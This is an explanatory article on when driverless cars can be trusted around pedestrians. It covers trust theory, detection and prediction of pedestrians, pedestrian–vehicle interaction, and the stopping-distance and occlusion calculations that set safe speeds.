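# When to trust autonomous machines with high-risk tasks: driverless cars among pedestrians

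## What does it mean to trust a driverless car around pedestrians?

A driverless car drives itself in ordinary traffic with nobody at the wheel. Engineers call the hardware and software that drive it an automated driving system (ADS). An ADS does all the driving within stated conditions and needs no human to watch the road. Most people encounter a driverless car as a robotaxi, which passengers summon through a phone app. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs by far the largest robotaxi service in the United States. Amazon's Zoox and Elon Musk's Tesla run smaller ones.

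Many ordinary cars also steer and brake by themselves for long stretches, which causes confusion. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts vehicles into six levels of automation, from 0 to 5, and the important boundary here is between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, the car at most assists with steering, speed or both, while a human driver must supervise and stays responsible. From Level 3 upward, an automated driving system (ADS) does the driving. A Level 3 car may still ask the person inside to take over, but a robotaxi is a Level 4 car and has to reach a safe stop without that help. Tesla has products on both sides of the boundary, driver assistance for private owners and taxis with nobody in the driver's seat, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

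The stated conditions make up the system's operating domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours for which its maker designed it and in which the authorities allow it to drive. These limits can be quite specific. In 2026 Tesla moved the end of its robotaxi hours in Austin, Texas, from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m. According to the Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes*, Musk said the service didn't run later because the company was still trying to avoid running over pets that are hard to see in the dark.

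### Trusted already, within limits

The public and its regulators already trust driverless cars around pedestrians to some extent, although people often say they do not. By mid-November 2026 Waymo operated in 15 American cities (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026), though *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) gave 13 "operating areas" on the same day. Waymo's fleet had passed 4,000 vehicles by September (dpa-AFX, *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa*, 2026), and Tesla was offering driverless rides in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. Zoox had obtained a federal exemption that let it charge for rides in its purpose-built vehicles in Las Vegas. Waymo was also preparing to open in London and Munich, and Baidu has run driverless taxis in Wuhan and other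 Chinese cities since 2022.

This permission has limits. Waymo tests on closed courses and then in phases on public roads before it opens a city, and in Denver, San Diego and Tampa it invited riders gradually at first. It had taken passengers onto freeways in only five of its areas when California barred it from the state's freeways in November 2026, and it then suspended freeway rides elsewhere too. Waymo reports fewer serious injuries than human drivers would cause over the same distance, but researchers who accept that driverless cars are probably safer in most conditions add that the comparison holds only where the cars are allowed to drive today. People therefore trust these cars within limits, but disagree about where those limits should be and what evidence would justify changing them.

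### The toll on foot

The latest official US count is 7,080 pedestrians killed in 2024, about 18 percent of all road deaths. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety, projects 6,529 for 2025, a fall of 8 percent, in its *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026). More than 71,000 pedestrians were injured in 2024, according to NHTSA's *Pedestrian Safety*. The deaths cluster in the darker months. Pedestrians made up 23 percent of road deaths in January 2024 and 13 percent in June, which is one reason to pay attention to the hours in an operating domain.

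The World Health Organization (WHO) counted 274,000 pedestrian deaths worldwide in 2021, 23 percent of all 1.19 million road deaths, as the magazine Down To Earth reported. *Road deaths fall by 21% globally* (2026), from the Emirati news agency WAM, gives a newer WHO total of 1.16 million road deaths in 2025. If the pedestrian share has not changed, about 267,000 of those killed were pedestrians.

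Human drivers were at the wheel in nearly all of these collisions. Deploying driverless cars too soon could add to the toll if they drive badly among pedestrians. Excessive caution is also dangerous, because cars that drive better than people can't save anyone until they are on the road.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In everyday speech, "trust" can mean a feeling about a machine, the act of using it, or the quality that makes it fit to use. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that researchers still cite for its definition of trust, separates these meanings. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, such as getting into the car. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. Someone uneasy about robotaxis may take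 one because no other ride is available, and someone who trusts them completely may drive because the wait is too long. Trustworthiness is a property of the machine and does not depend on how anyone feels about it.

Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Over-trust is trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities. One of their examples is the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let the ship drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. They call the opposite error "distrust", though "under-trust" is clearer, since some machines deserve to be distrusted. Their example is paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

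Two other ideas from the same review apply well to driverless cars. Resolution is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. A rider who trusts every robotaxi equally, whichever company built it, has poor resolution. Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function. A person might reasonably trust a car to stop for someone in a marked crosswalk but not to respond correctly to a road worker waving traffic through by hand.

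In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) give a later and more formal account, which covers the sources of trust as well as its amount. They start from a contract, a stated behaviour that a person expects of the machine, such as giving way to people on foot. A machine is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. A person trusts the machine if they perceive it as trustworthy to that contract and accept vulnerability to what it does, so there is no trust where the person perceives no risk. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) restates this as trusting a machine to uphold a contract in a given context, which for a robotaxi is its operating domain.

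On this account, trust is warranted only if the machine's trustworthiness causes it. Researchers can test this by measuring how much people trust the machine, changing its real capability, for instance by handicapping it, and measuring trust again. If trust does not change, something else was producing it. If a rider's confidence comes from a clean cabin and a well-designed app, an engineer could halve the range at which the car detects pedestrians and the rider would feel just as safe, at least until something went wrong. That trust is unwarranted even if the car is excellent. This makes the formal account stricter than Lee and See's calibration, which a person could achieve by luck.

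Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two ways that a system's trustworthiness can lead people to trust it. Intrinsic trust comes from understanding how the system reaches its decisions and judging that reasoning to be sound. Few passengers or regulators could do that for the large neural networks in a modern ADS. Extrinsic trust comes from evidence of the system's behaviour, which can be the opinion of an expert who has examined it, its record after release, or its results on purpose-built tests. All of these depend on the quality of the evaluation, and in particular on whether the cases in it resemble those the machine will meet later. A flawless record on dry suburban streets is weak evidence that a car can be trusted on a crowded street in the rain. In practice, warranted trust means relying on a machine to the extent that the evidence of its abilities supports.

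### Who has to decide

The passenger fits the definitions best, because they know the car has no driver, choose it for a particular trip, get something in return and can decline next time.

A regulator's position is different because, as Jacovi and colleagues point out, an expert who vets a system need not be vulnerable to it and so may never "trust" it in their sense. The official who signs a permit judges trustworthiness on behalf of other people, most of whom will never read the evidence. An insurer does carry a risk, but a financial one. It can misjudge many individual crashes and stay solvent as long as premiums cover the average, so its willingness to write a policy is useful evidence of the expected cost but poor evidence of whether the car is prone to a rare, fatal failure.

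Pedestrians never agreed to share the road with driverless cars. A pedestrian who steps into the road without noticing that the approaching car has no driver is exposed to it but has not accepted that vulnerability, and so, on the formal definition, does not trust it. A pedestrian who does notice, and objects, can opt out only by staying off the street. Even local officials can be in this position. "We didn't even know when the robotaxis were coming," Marni Von Wilpert, a San Diego city councilmember, told the Los Angeles Times.

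Pedestrians never agreed to share the street with human drivers or with driverless cars, which is a good reason to judge the machine against the drivers it would replace rather than against a street with no cars. However, a passenger's consent still can't stand in for a pedestrian's. High demand for rides shows that passengers like the service, but it doesn't measure how the car behaves around pedestrians.

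### One person steps off a kerb

An automated driving system (ADS) drives by looping through four jobs many times a second. For example, a car might be travelling at 25 miles an hour along a city street when a woman on the pavement ahead turns towards the road and steps down.

A driverless car first has to detect a pedestrian. Its cameras, radar and, on Waymo's and Zoox's vehicles, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) pick up signals from where she is standing. Software has to separate those signals from those of the lamp post beside her, classify them as a pedestrian, and estimate her position, speed and direction.

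The software then predicts where the pedestrian will be when the car arrives, which matters more than where she is now. It generates several possible paths for the next few seconds and gives each a probability. She may walk straight across, stop at the edge of the lane to let the car pass, or step back.

Planning means choosing a path and speed for the car given those possibilities. The software compares options such as holding speed, easing off, braking hard or moving over within the lane. Braking hard for everybody who stands near a kerb would make the car useless and risk collisions from behind, but waiting until the woman's intention is certain might leave too little room to stop. Acting means sending commands for the chosen option to the brakes and steering. By then the sensors have new measurements, which show the woman a few centimetres further into the road, and the loop starts again.

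Some developers train one neural network to do several of these jobs, but each job still has to be done, and a mistake in one still affects those that follow. If the system never detects the woman, it cannot predict her path. If it detects her but wrongly predicts that she will wait, even a sound planner may keep the car at the same speed.

This is a high-risk task partly because mistakes can do permanent harm. A lender can reconsider a loan that its software wrongly refused, but death is irreversible and many serious injuries last for life. There is also very little time to react. At an ordinary walking pace, the woman needs about a second and a half to cover the two metres between the kerb and the car's path, and the car travels some 16 metres in that time. No remote human supervisor could study the scene and respond that quickly.

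The task is also complex because the street is full of people who make their own decisions and often break the rules. Pedestrians cross against the light, cyclists ride the wrong way, and drivers wave pedestrians across when they shouldn't. To be safe on a real street, a car has to be safe around people who break the law. The "safe system" approach to road safety, which governments recommitted to in a United Nations declaration in July 2026, assumes that people will always make mistakes on the road.

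Nobody can list in advance every situation a driverless car will meet. A lift also carries people at some risk to their lives, but it runs in a closed shaft where engineers can list nearly everything that might happen. City streets keep producing situations that seem obvious only afterwards. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because a software fault led some of them to drive into standing water, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), and its cars have halted at intersections during a power cut. A developer who has checked a thousand times that a car stops for an adult in a crosswalk still knows rather little about how it will respond to a child who runs out between two parked vans.

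## Why are pedestrians hard for a machine to see and predict?

Pedestrians are harder for an automated driving system (ADS) to detect and predict than other vehicles are. Cars are large and metallic, vary little in shape and can't move sideways. A person is narrow, may be crouching or carrying a child, and can go from standing still to walking across a lane in about a second. Pedestrians also watch the traffic and change their minds because of it, so what they do next depends partly on what the car does.

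### Cameras, lidar and radar

A camera records colour and fine detail, so it is the best sensor for telling a person from a post and picking up cues such as which way someone is facing. It depends on light from elsewhere, so it works poorly in the dark, and glare or a dirty lens also degrades the picture. A flat image doesn't measure distance directly, so software has to infer it from a person's apparent size, from where their feet meet the road, or by comparing the views of several cameras.

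Lidar measures distance directly by timing its laser pulses. A pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has bounced off something 30 metres away. Because lidar supplies its own light, it works as well at midnight as at noon, but its measurements become sparser with distance. If neighbouring beams are 0.2 degrees apart, about five of them fall across a person half a metre wide at 30 metres, and only one or two at 100 metres. Heavy rain and fog also scatter the pulses.

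Radar sends out radio waves, which pass through fog and rain much better than light does. It also measures speed directly, because movement towards or away from the sensor shifts the frequency of the echo. But a pedestrian crossing at right angles to the car is moving neither towards it nor away from it, so her echo shifts by about the same amount as one from a lamp post. Radar is also poor at separating objects close together, and the strong echo from a parked car can drown out the weak one from a person beside it.

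Engineers combine data from the sensors in two main ways. In late fusion, each sensor's software produces its own list of objects, and another program matches the lists. In early fusion, one neural network receives the raw measurements, often laid out on a common map of the ground. Early fusion can detect a person from evidence too faint for any single sensor, such as a few dark pixels and a handful of lidar points in the same spot, but it is harder to trace which sensor caused an error. With either method, tracking software links detections from one moment to the next, so that the system doesn't lose track of someone who passes behind a lamp post.

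Several sensors are safer than one to the extent that they fail at different times. If a camera and a lidar each missed 5 percent of pedestrians independently, together they would miss only 0.25 percent. Darkness affects the camera but not the lidar, so having both helps a lot at night. However, a parked van hides a pedestrian from both at once, which engineers call occlusion. No detector can find someone who is completely hidden, so the car can only allow for the possibility that someone is there, mainly by driving more slowly.

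### Whom detectors miss

Most published evidence on detection comes from cameras. Researchers run a detector on street photographs in which human annotators have drawn a box around every pedestrian, then compare its boxes with the annotators'. A pedestrian usually counts as found if the area the two boxes share is at least half of the total area they cover. The miss rate is the fraction of pedestrians the detector fails to find.

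In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight detectors in this way on four sets of images from European and American streets. They used only easy cases, in which people were at least 50 pixels tall and had little or nothing in front of them. On average, the detectors missed 19 percent of adults by day and 38 percent at night. The night rate ranged from 7 percent for the best detector, Cascade R-CNN, to 73 percent for the worst.

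On average, the eight detectors missed 44 percent of children and 24 percent of adults. Li and colleagues describe the difference as "20.14% higher", but it is 20 percentage points, which means the detectors missed children almost twice as often. All eight showed the gap, including better ones such as Faster R-CNN, which missed only 5 percent of adults but 26 percent of children. Li and colleagues attribute this largely to size, since a small body fills fewer pixels. The collections held just 591 labelled children against 19,524 adults, and only 68 of the children were in the collection shot entirely at night, so the 63 percent miss rate for children at night is a rough estimate. The evidence that detectors miss children more often than adults is much firmer, since the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 pairings of detector and collection.

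Older and newer studies differ on whether detectors miss darker-skinned pedestrians more often. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) tested two general research-grade object detectors on one dataset and found that they did. Li and colleagues later tested eight detectors and found average miss rates of 30.2 percent for lighter-skinned and 29.7 percent for darker-skinned people, a difference that was not statistically significant. Three of the eight did show a significant gap, of 2 to 4 percentage points, but they missed lighter-skinned people more often. The sample included only 789 darker-skinned pedestrians, so a small disparity could still exist, though one as large as the gap between adults and children is unlikely. The detectors missed women and men at similar rates by day, but at night they missed women 3.4 percentage points more often.

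Posture and partial occlusion also affect detection. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities. When a hip, knee or ankle was hidden, the miss rate was on average 21 percentage points higher than when that joint was visible. The increase was 12 points for a shoulder, elbow or wrist and 5 points for part of the head. This is a problem on the streets where robotaxis work, because a parked car hides the lower half of anyone who steps out from behind it. The detectors also missed people seen from the side more often than people seen from the front (by 3 points) or back (by 6 points), and people seen from the side are often crossing.

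The miss rate was 7 points higher for people who stood with their legs together, as many do while waiting at a kerb, than for people with their legs apart or a knee bent. Bent elbows lowered the miss rate by 5 points. Khoshkdahan and colleagues note that people bend their elbows to hold a phone or push a cart, among other things, but pushed objects may still make a pedestrian harder to detect. A bicycle or a loaded trolley changes the whole outline and may hide the legs. The pedestrian whom an Uber test car killed in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 was pushing a bicycle.

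These figures come from public research models working from single photographs, so they are not miss rates for robotaxis. A robotaxi gets many looks every second, and Waymo's and Zoox's vehicles also have lidar and radar. Repeated looks help less than one might expect, though, because a child who is small and in the dark in one image will be small and in the dark in the next. The results are most useful for showing which pedestrians a company should test for separately and how much an overall average can hide.

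The miss rate also depends on how much confidence the developer requires before the software reports a person. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues raised the required confidence from zero to 75 percent, the miss rate of one version of YOLOv12, a recent general-purpose detector, rose from 6 percent to 62 percent. When the required confidence is low, however, the software reports people who aren't there. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) fed several kinds of false information to simulated cars crossing an intersection without signals. Over 18,356 runs, phantom objects significantly raised the odds of a collision, as did missed objects, blind regions and delays. The cross traffic consisted of vehicles, so these effects may differ in size for pedestrians.

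Detectors can also lose accuracy in a new place. In tests by Li and colleagues on American streets in daylight, the four detectors designed for pedestrians missed 37 to 60 percent of people, while the four general-purpose detectors missed 3 to 7 percent. Khoshkdahan and colleagues used three of the same pedestrian detectors, in versions trained on CityPersons, a collection of German street scenes. If Li and colleagues' versions were also trained on CityPersons, the move from German to American streets probably explains part of the gap.

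### Several possible futures

Once the software has detected the woman at the kerb, it has to predict where she will go. Suppose she is equally likely to cross or wait. A model that predicts a single path and is trained to keep its average error low will tend to place her between the two outcomes, perhaps a metre into the road. She is unlikely to stop there, so a planner that relied on that path would prepare the car for the wrong event.

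Modern models therefore output several possible paths instead, each with a probability. For the woman, a model might predict a 60 percent chance that she waits, 30 percent that she walks straight across and 10 percent that she crosses diagonally. The planner can then slow the car in case she walks straight across, even though she is more likely to wait.

Researchers score such models against recordings of what people did. Displacement error is the distance in metres between the predicted position and the real one. Averaged over every time step it is the average displacement error, and at the last time step alone it is the final displacement error. For a model with several paths, benchmarks commonly score only the path that came closest:

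minimum average displacement error = the smallest value, over all paths k, of (1/T) × Σ |pₖ(t) − a(t)|

Here pₖ(t) is the position on path k at time t, a(t) is the person's real position, and T is the number of time steps. The miss rate for prediction, unlike the one for detection, is the share of cases in which no path ended within a set distance, often two metres, of the person's real final position.

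A model can have a low average error and still miss the one pedestrian who steps into the road. In a hypothetical example, ten people stand at a kerb. Nine wait and one walks into the road at 1.4 metres per second. Model A predicts that all ten will wait. Its error is 0.1 metres for each of the nine who do. For the tenth, it is 1.4 metres after one second, 2.8 after two and 4.2 after three, an average of 2.8. Model B correctly predicts that the tenth will cross, but its error is 0.5 metres for each person, so its average error is higher than Model A's 0.37 metres.

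| | Error for each of the nine who wait | Error for the one who crosses | Average error | Miss rate at 2 metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 m | 2.8 m | 0.37 m | 10% |
| Model B | 0.5 m | 0.5 m | 0.50 m | 0% |

Model A has the lower average error, though it gives no warning of the only person in danger. The miss rate catches this failure, but it ignores the probability assigned to each path. If Model A added a second path for everyone, straight across the road with a probability of 0.1 percent, its miss rate would fall to zero, but a planner that ignored such improbable paths would still drive on. A better test would also check the probabilities. For example, pedestrians should take about one in ten of the paths to which a model gives a probability of 10 percent.

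Other models, called crossing-intention models, predict only whether a person is about to cross, using cues such as posture, head direction and distance from the kerb. Their scores also need careful interpretation. If 10 of every 100 people near a kerb cross, a model that always predicts "no" is 90 percent accurate but misses everyone who steps out. The useful measures are the share of real crossings the model predicts and how early it predicts them, since a correct prediction half a second before a collision leaves too little time to stop.

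Many models of traffic behaviour are based on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large public collection of movements recorded by Waymo's cars. In *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) give three reasons to doubt that it captures real behaviour faithfully: Waymo processes the data by unpublished methods, nobody has measured the errors in it, and the recordings are cut into 20-second clips. They studied vehicles, but the same doubts apply to pedestrians. For instance, if the processing smooths the tracks, it could make the sudden lunges that safety researchers most want to study look more gradual than they were.

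Pedestrians behave differently from city to city. In London they may legally cross almost anywhere, while in Munich crossing against a red signal can bring a fine. A model trained in one of these cities would start with the wrong probabilities of people crossing in the other, even if its detector worked perfectly in both. A good benchmark score in one city is therefore weak evidence that the model will predict well in another, and a company has to measure its predictions again on local streets.

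### When the pedestrian responds to the car

Pedestrians also react to the car, and software that ignores this can end up unable to move. The roboticists Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause named this the "freezing robot" problem in 2010. It arises when a robot predicts each person's path separately. Each path becomes less certain the further ahead the software predicts, so in a crowd the areas where people might walk soon overlap and cover all the space in front of the robot. *Frozone* (2020), which proposes a remedy, describes how the robot halts or oscillates when its collision-avoidance software calculates that every possible velocity might lead to a collision.

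*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that even a robot that knew everyone's path exactly could still freeze if it had no model of cooperation. People in a crowd make room for someone walking towards them, but a planner that treats their paths as fixed cannot count on a gap opening. *Frozone* instead identifies the pedestrians who are likely to cause a freeze, so that the robot can steer around them. A car in a lane has much less freedom to do this than a small robot has.

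Cars can also freeze because people learn to take advantage of them. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to argue this, treating a crossing as a game of chicken in which each side wants the other to give way but both lose badly if neither does. Pedestrians usually give way to human drivers, even when they have priority, because the driver might be drunk or looking at a phone. A driverless car is neither drunk nor distracted, and it obeys the law. Once pedestrians know this, they can step out and make it stop.

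A pedestrian gains by stepping out in front of a car if the chance that it fails to stop, multiplied by the time they would give up to avoid a collision, is less than the time they would spend waiting. Suppose waiting takes ten seconds and the pedestrian would give up ten million seconds, about four months, to avoid a collision. The break-even chance is then one in a million. A pedestrian who believes that human drivers fail to stop once in 10,000 times will wait for a human driver, but will walk out in front of a machine if they believe it fails once in ten million.

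In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), a summary for planners, Millard-Ball imagines city centres where people cross at will and cars move slowly. Cities could respond by fencing off pavements and removing crosswalks, or by giving more of the street to pedestrians. His argument applies only when the car has room to stop and the pedestrian can tell that it is driverless. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* reports his caveat that during a slow rollout people may not know which cars are automated. That uncertainty would do little to deter people from stepping in front of Waymo's cars, whose roof sensors make them easy to recognise.

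Evidence on whether people behave this way is mixed. In a survey by Zhao and colleagues, summarised in *Wait or cross?* (2026), 493 people in Australia reported a stronger intention to make risky crossings in front of automated vehicles than in front of human-driven ones. In another survey it covers, of 589 people in China, those who trusted automated vehicles more were more willing to cross. Both surveys measured only stated intentions. *Decoding pedestrian and automated vehicle interactions using immersive virtual reality* (2020) found that participants in a virtual-reality experiment were more cautious around automated vehicles, and attributed this to unfamiliarity. If so, the caution should fade as robotaxis become common.

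Field experiments have not settled whether pedestrians react differently to driverless cars. Several researchers hid the driver of an ordinary car so that it appeared to drive itself. According to *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2020), one study found people less comfortable crossing in front of the apparently driverless car, and two found that they crossed much as usual. The cars moved slowly for safety, so the results may not hold on faster streets. Individuals also vary a great deal. In *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments* (2025), ten people had 224 encounters with an automated vehicle on a fixed track, and their responses ranged from always stopping for it to ignoring its path whether or not it gave a warning.

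In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tested the game of chicken with a real vehicle. Their program divides the approach to the crossing point into small steps, and at each step both sides choose to go fast or slow. It works backwards from the possible endings to find the best strategy for each side. The vehicle becomes more likely to yield as the two get closer, but it always keeps some chance of not yielding, because pedestrians would have no reason to wait for a vehicle that was certain to yield.

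Twenty-seven people each made 20 crossings in front of this vehicle. When the two were on course to collide, the pedestrian gave way 43 percent of the time and the vehicle 57 percent. The pedestrians' behaviour fitted the model best if they would give up only three seconds to avoid a "crash", far less than people would give up to avoid a real one. Soni and Fox suggest that people were partly avoiding the discomfort of a near miss. The pedestrians also had good reason to feel safe, since the vehicle moved at 0.2 metres per second and a human operator could stop it.

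The operator made three emergency stops. All three pedestrians involved said afterwards that they had been testing the operator on purpose and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. Three incidents are few, but they support Millard-Ball's central claim fairly directly, because these people acted aggressively when they were confident that something would stop the vehicle. Soni and Fox's remedy, a small programmed chance of not yielding, is harder to transfer to the street. It is tolerable at 0.2 metres per second but would be very hard to defend at 25 miles an hour. They point out, however, that a brief intrusion into someone's personal space might replace the threat of a collision.

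Robotaxis in service do not always yield either, which weakens Millard-Ball's premise. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist in San Francisco, recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars driving past as he tried to use a marked crosswalk. Fowler would take one step into the road and pause to see whether the car would stop. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*, Waymo replied that its cars consider "signals of pedestrian intent", including forward motion. Fowler and the car therefore each depended on a signal from the other, and the software treated a pedestrian who paused out of caution like one who did not mean to cross. Fowler answered that California law requires cars to stop for anyone in a crosswalk, whatever that person seems to intend.

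Waymo has since deliberately made its cars more forceful. Chris Ludwick, a product manager there, said that overly passive cars become disruptive and that the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive", without which it could not have expanded in busy San Francisco, according to Human Progress' *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*. Too much deference can also cause crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* counted 78 serious Waymo crashes between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026, and in six of them another vehicle rear-ended a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian or a vehicle. But WRVO's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) linked the more assertive driving to abrupt lane changes and illegal U-turns. Developers therefore have to balance the risks of too much deference against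 those of too much assertiveness.

A car could instead tell people what it is going to do, with lights, text or symbols on its bodywork. *Walking with Robots* (2026) describes a "halting problem" that researchers found in videos of real traffic, where a self-driving car stops and, with no driver to nod, nobody can tell whether it is yielding. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) found that signalling that the car would yield made people more willing to cross and quicker to decide, but that people still relied on the car's motion and that early braking was itself a clear signal. Clérigo, Schrapel and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Strategies for Multimodal Bidirectional Interactions between Pedestrians and AVs* that a reassuring display can lead people to stop checking what the car is doing, and that when several pedestrians are present,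 nobody can be sure whom the message is for. Their own prototype sends messages to a pedestrian's augmented-reality headset and accepts spoken requests and gestures in return, which is of little use to the many people who will never wear one. For now, slowing down early and visibly is the signal that works for the most people.

### What end-to-end driving changes

In a traditional ADS, separate programs for detection, prediction and planning pass information along in formats that engineers designed, such as a list of objects with positions and speeds. Anything that doesn't fit the format is lost, so if the list has no field for a hesitant glance, the planner can't take it into account.

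An end-to-end model is a neural network, or a set of networks that developers train together, that turns sensor data into a path for the car with far fewer hand-built interfaces in between. It learns largely by imitating recorded human driving. Tesla and the British company Wayve have both taken this approach, which could help with several of the problems above. A network that has learned to slow down for odd shapes in the road doesn't have to decide first whether a shape is a person, a bicycle or a trolley. One that has learned from thousands of real encounters at crosswalks may pick up how drivers and pedestrians make room for each other without anyone writing down the rules. But it will also pick up human drivers' bad habits unless its developers remove them, and few recordings contain the rare emergencies that matter most, so it has little to imitate when one happens.

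The main drawback of end-to-end models is that outsiders have less to inspect. After a collision involving a traditional system, an investigator can check whether the object list contained the pedestrian, which paths the software predicted for her and why the planner kept its speed. An end-to-end model may offer no such record. Some developers have their networks produce object lists and predicted paths as extra outputs, which helps, but a correct box around the pedestrian doesn't prove that the network used it to choose the car's speed. End-to-end models also have to be tested differently. Nascimento and colleagues ran their experiments by corrupting the information that passes from perception to control, but a fully end-to-end model has no such point where testers can insert an error. They have to alter the sensor data instead and watch how the car drives.

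## Can a car drive so that a pedestrian's mistake does not kill?

A driverless car can't avoid every pedestrian who steps out in front of it, but if it is already going slowly enough, the mistake will rarely be fatal. How slowly it has to go depends on how far ahead it can see, how quickly it reacts and how hard it can brake. Better software can shorten the reaction time, but it can't detect someone hidden behind a parked van or give the tyres more grip.

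### Stopping distance

A car covers some distance before its brakes take effect, and then more while it slows down:

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the car's speed, t is the time between the person coming into view and the brakes taking effect, and a is the deceleration. The first term is proportional to speed. The second is proportional to the square of speed, so a car going twice as fast travels four times as far while braking.

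The table assumes a deceleration of 0.8 g (7.85 metres per second squared), which good tyres can achieve on dry asphalt. It also assumes a reaction time of half a second for a fast machine and a second and a half for an attentive but surprised human. These are round figures for illustration, not measurements of particular cars or drivers.

| Speed | Braking distance for either | Total for the machine | Total for the human |
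|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | 2.9 m | 6.2 m | 12.9 m |
| 25 mph | 8.0 m | 13.5 m | 24.7 m |
| 40 mph | 20.4 m | 29.3 m | 47.2 m |
| 70 mph | 62.4 m | 78.0 m | 109.3 m |

At 15 mph the machine stops in less than half the human's distance. At 70 mph it needs more than 70 percent of the human's distance, because most of the stopping distance is braking, where the machine has no advantage. Rain can also cancel most of the benefit of a faster reaction. If a wet road halves the deceleration to 0.4 g, the machine needs 21.5 metres to stop from 25 mph, not much less than the human needs on a dry road.

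Suppose a child steps out 12 metres ahead. At 25 mph, the machine brakes in time to slow to 11 mph before hitting her, while the human hits her before the brakes take effect. At 20 mph, the machine stops more than two metres short of her. But a human who had already slowed to 15 mph would hit her at about 8.5 mph, so in this example driving 10 mph slower reduces the impact speed more than reacting a full second sooner.

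### Impact speed and the risk of death

A pedestrian's chance of surviving a crash depends heavily on the car's speed at impact. *The relationship between impact speed and the probability of pedestrian fatality during a vehicle-pedestrian crash* (Hussain, Feng and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 20 studies. The estimated risk of death was 5 percent at 30 km/h (19 mph), 10 percent at 37 km/h (23 mph), 50 percent at 59 km/h (37 mph) and 90 percent at 80 km/h (50 mph). Each extra kilometre per hour raised the odds of death by 11 percent (95 percent confidence interval 10 to 12 percent).

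That interval describes only how steeply the risk rises, so it makes the curve look more certain than it is. If the midpoint stays at 59 km/h, the interval puts the risk at 30 km/h between about 4 and 6 percent, but estimates of the midpoint vary between studies. Rosén and Sander (2009), in *Pedestrian fatality risk as a function of car impact speed*, used detailed German investigations of crashes involving adults. Their formula gives a risk of about 8 percent at 50 km/h, compared with nearly 30 percent on the combined curve. They attribute most of the difference between their results and earlier ones to samples that contained too many severe crashes, since pedestrians with minor injuries may never enter the records. Hussain and colleagues also found signs of publication bias in the studies they combined.

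The exact risk at any one speed is therefore uncertain, perhaps by a factor of three, but every study finds that risk rises steeply with speed. Even Rosén and Sander's low estimates put the risk at 50 km/h more than five times as high as at 30 km/h. The risk also depends on age. Tefft (2011), in *Impact Speed and a Pedestrian's Risk of Severe Injury or Death*, found that a 70-year-old hit at 25 mph runs about the same risk as a 30-year-old hit at 35 mph. A planner that used one average curve would underestimate the danger to old people.

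A braking car also loses most of its speed near the end of its braking distance. Halfway through, it is still moving at 71 percent of its original speed. A metre or two of extra room can therefore turn a dangerous impact into a light one or prevent it.

### People the car cannot see yet

These calculations start when the person comes into view, which may be very late on a street lined with parked vehicles. Occlusion-aware planning therefore makes the car allow for people it hasn't detected. The software maps the ground its sensors can see, places an imaginary pedestrian at the edge of each hidden area, and assumes that this person may move towards the road at any moment. It limits the car's speed so that the car could still avoid them. As the car moves forward and its sensors can see into the gap between two vans, the imaginary pedestrian there is removed and the speed limit rises.

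The limit depends on how long a pedestrian takes to reach the car's path. Suppose there is a sideways gap g between the parked vehicles and the path of the car, and the pedestrian moves at speed u. She is in front of the car g/u seconds after she appears. If she appears far enough ahead, the car can stop. If she appears when the car is almost level with her, it will have passed the spot before she gets there. Between the two is a stretch of road where the car can neither stop nor get past in time. That stretch shrinks as the car slows down, and it vanishes when

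v ≤ 2a × (g/u − t)

With the same machine and dry road as before, the highest speeds that satisfy this rule are:

| Gap to the parked vehicles | Pedestrian walks at 1.4 m/s | Pedestrian runs at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 7.5 mph | no safe speed |
| 1.5 m | 20 mph | no safe speed |
| 2 m | 33 mph | 6 mph |
| 3 m | 58 mph | 18 mph |

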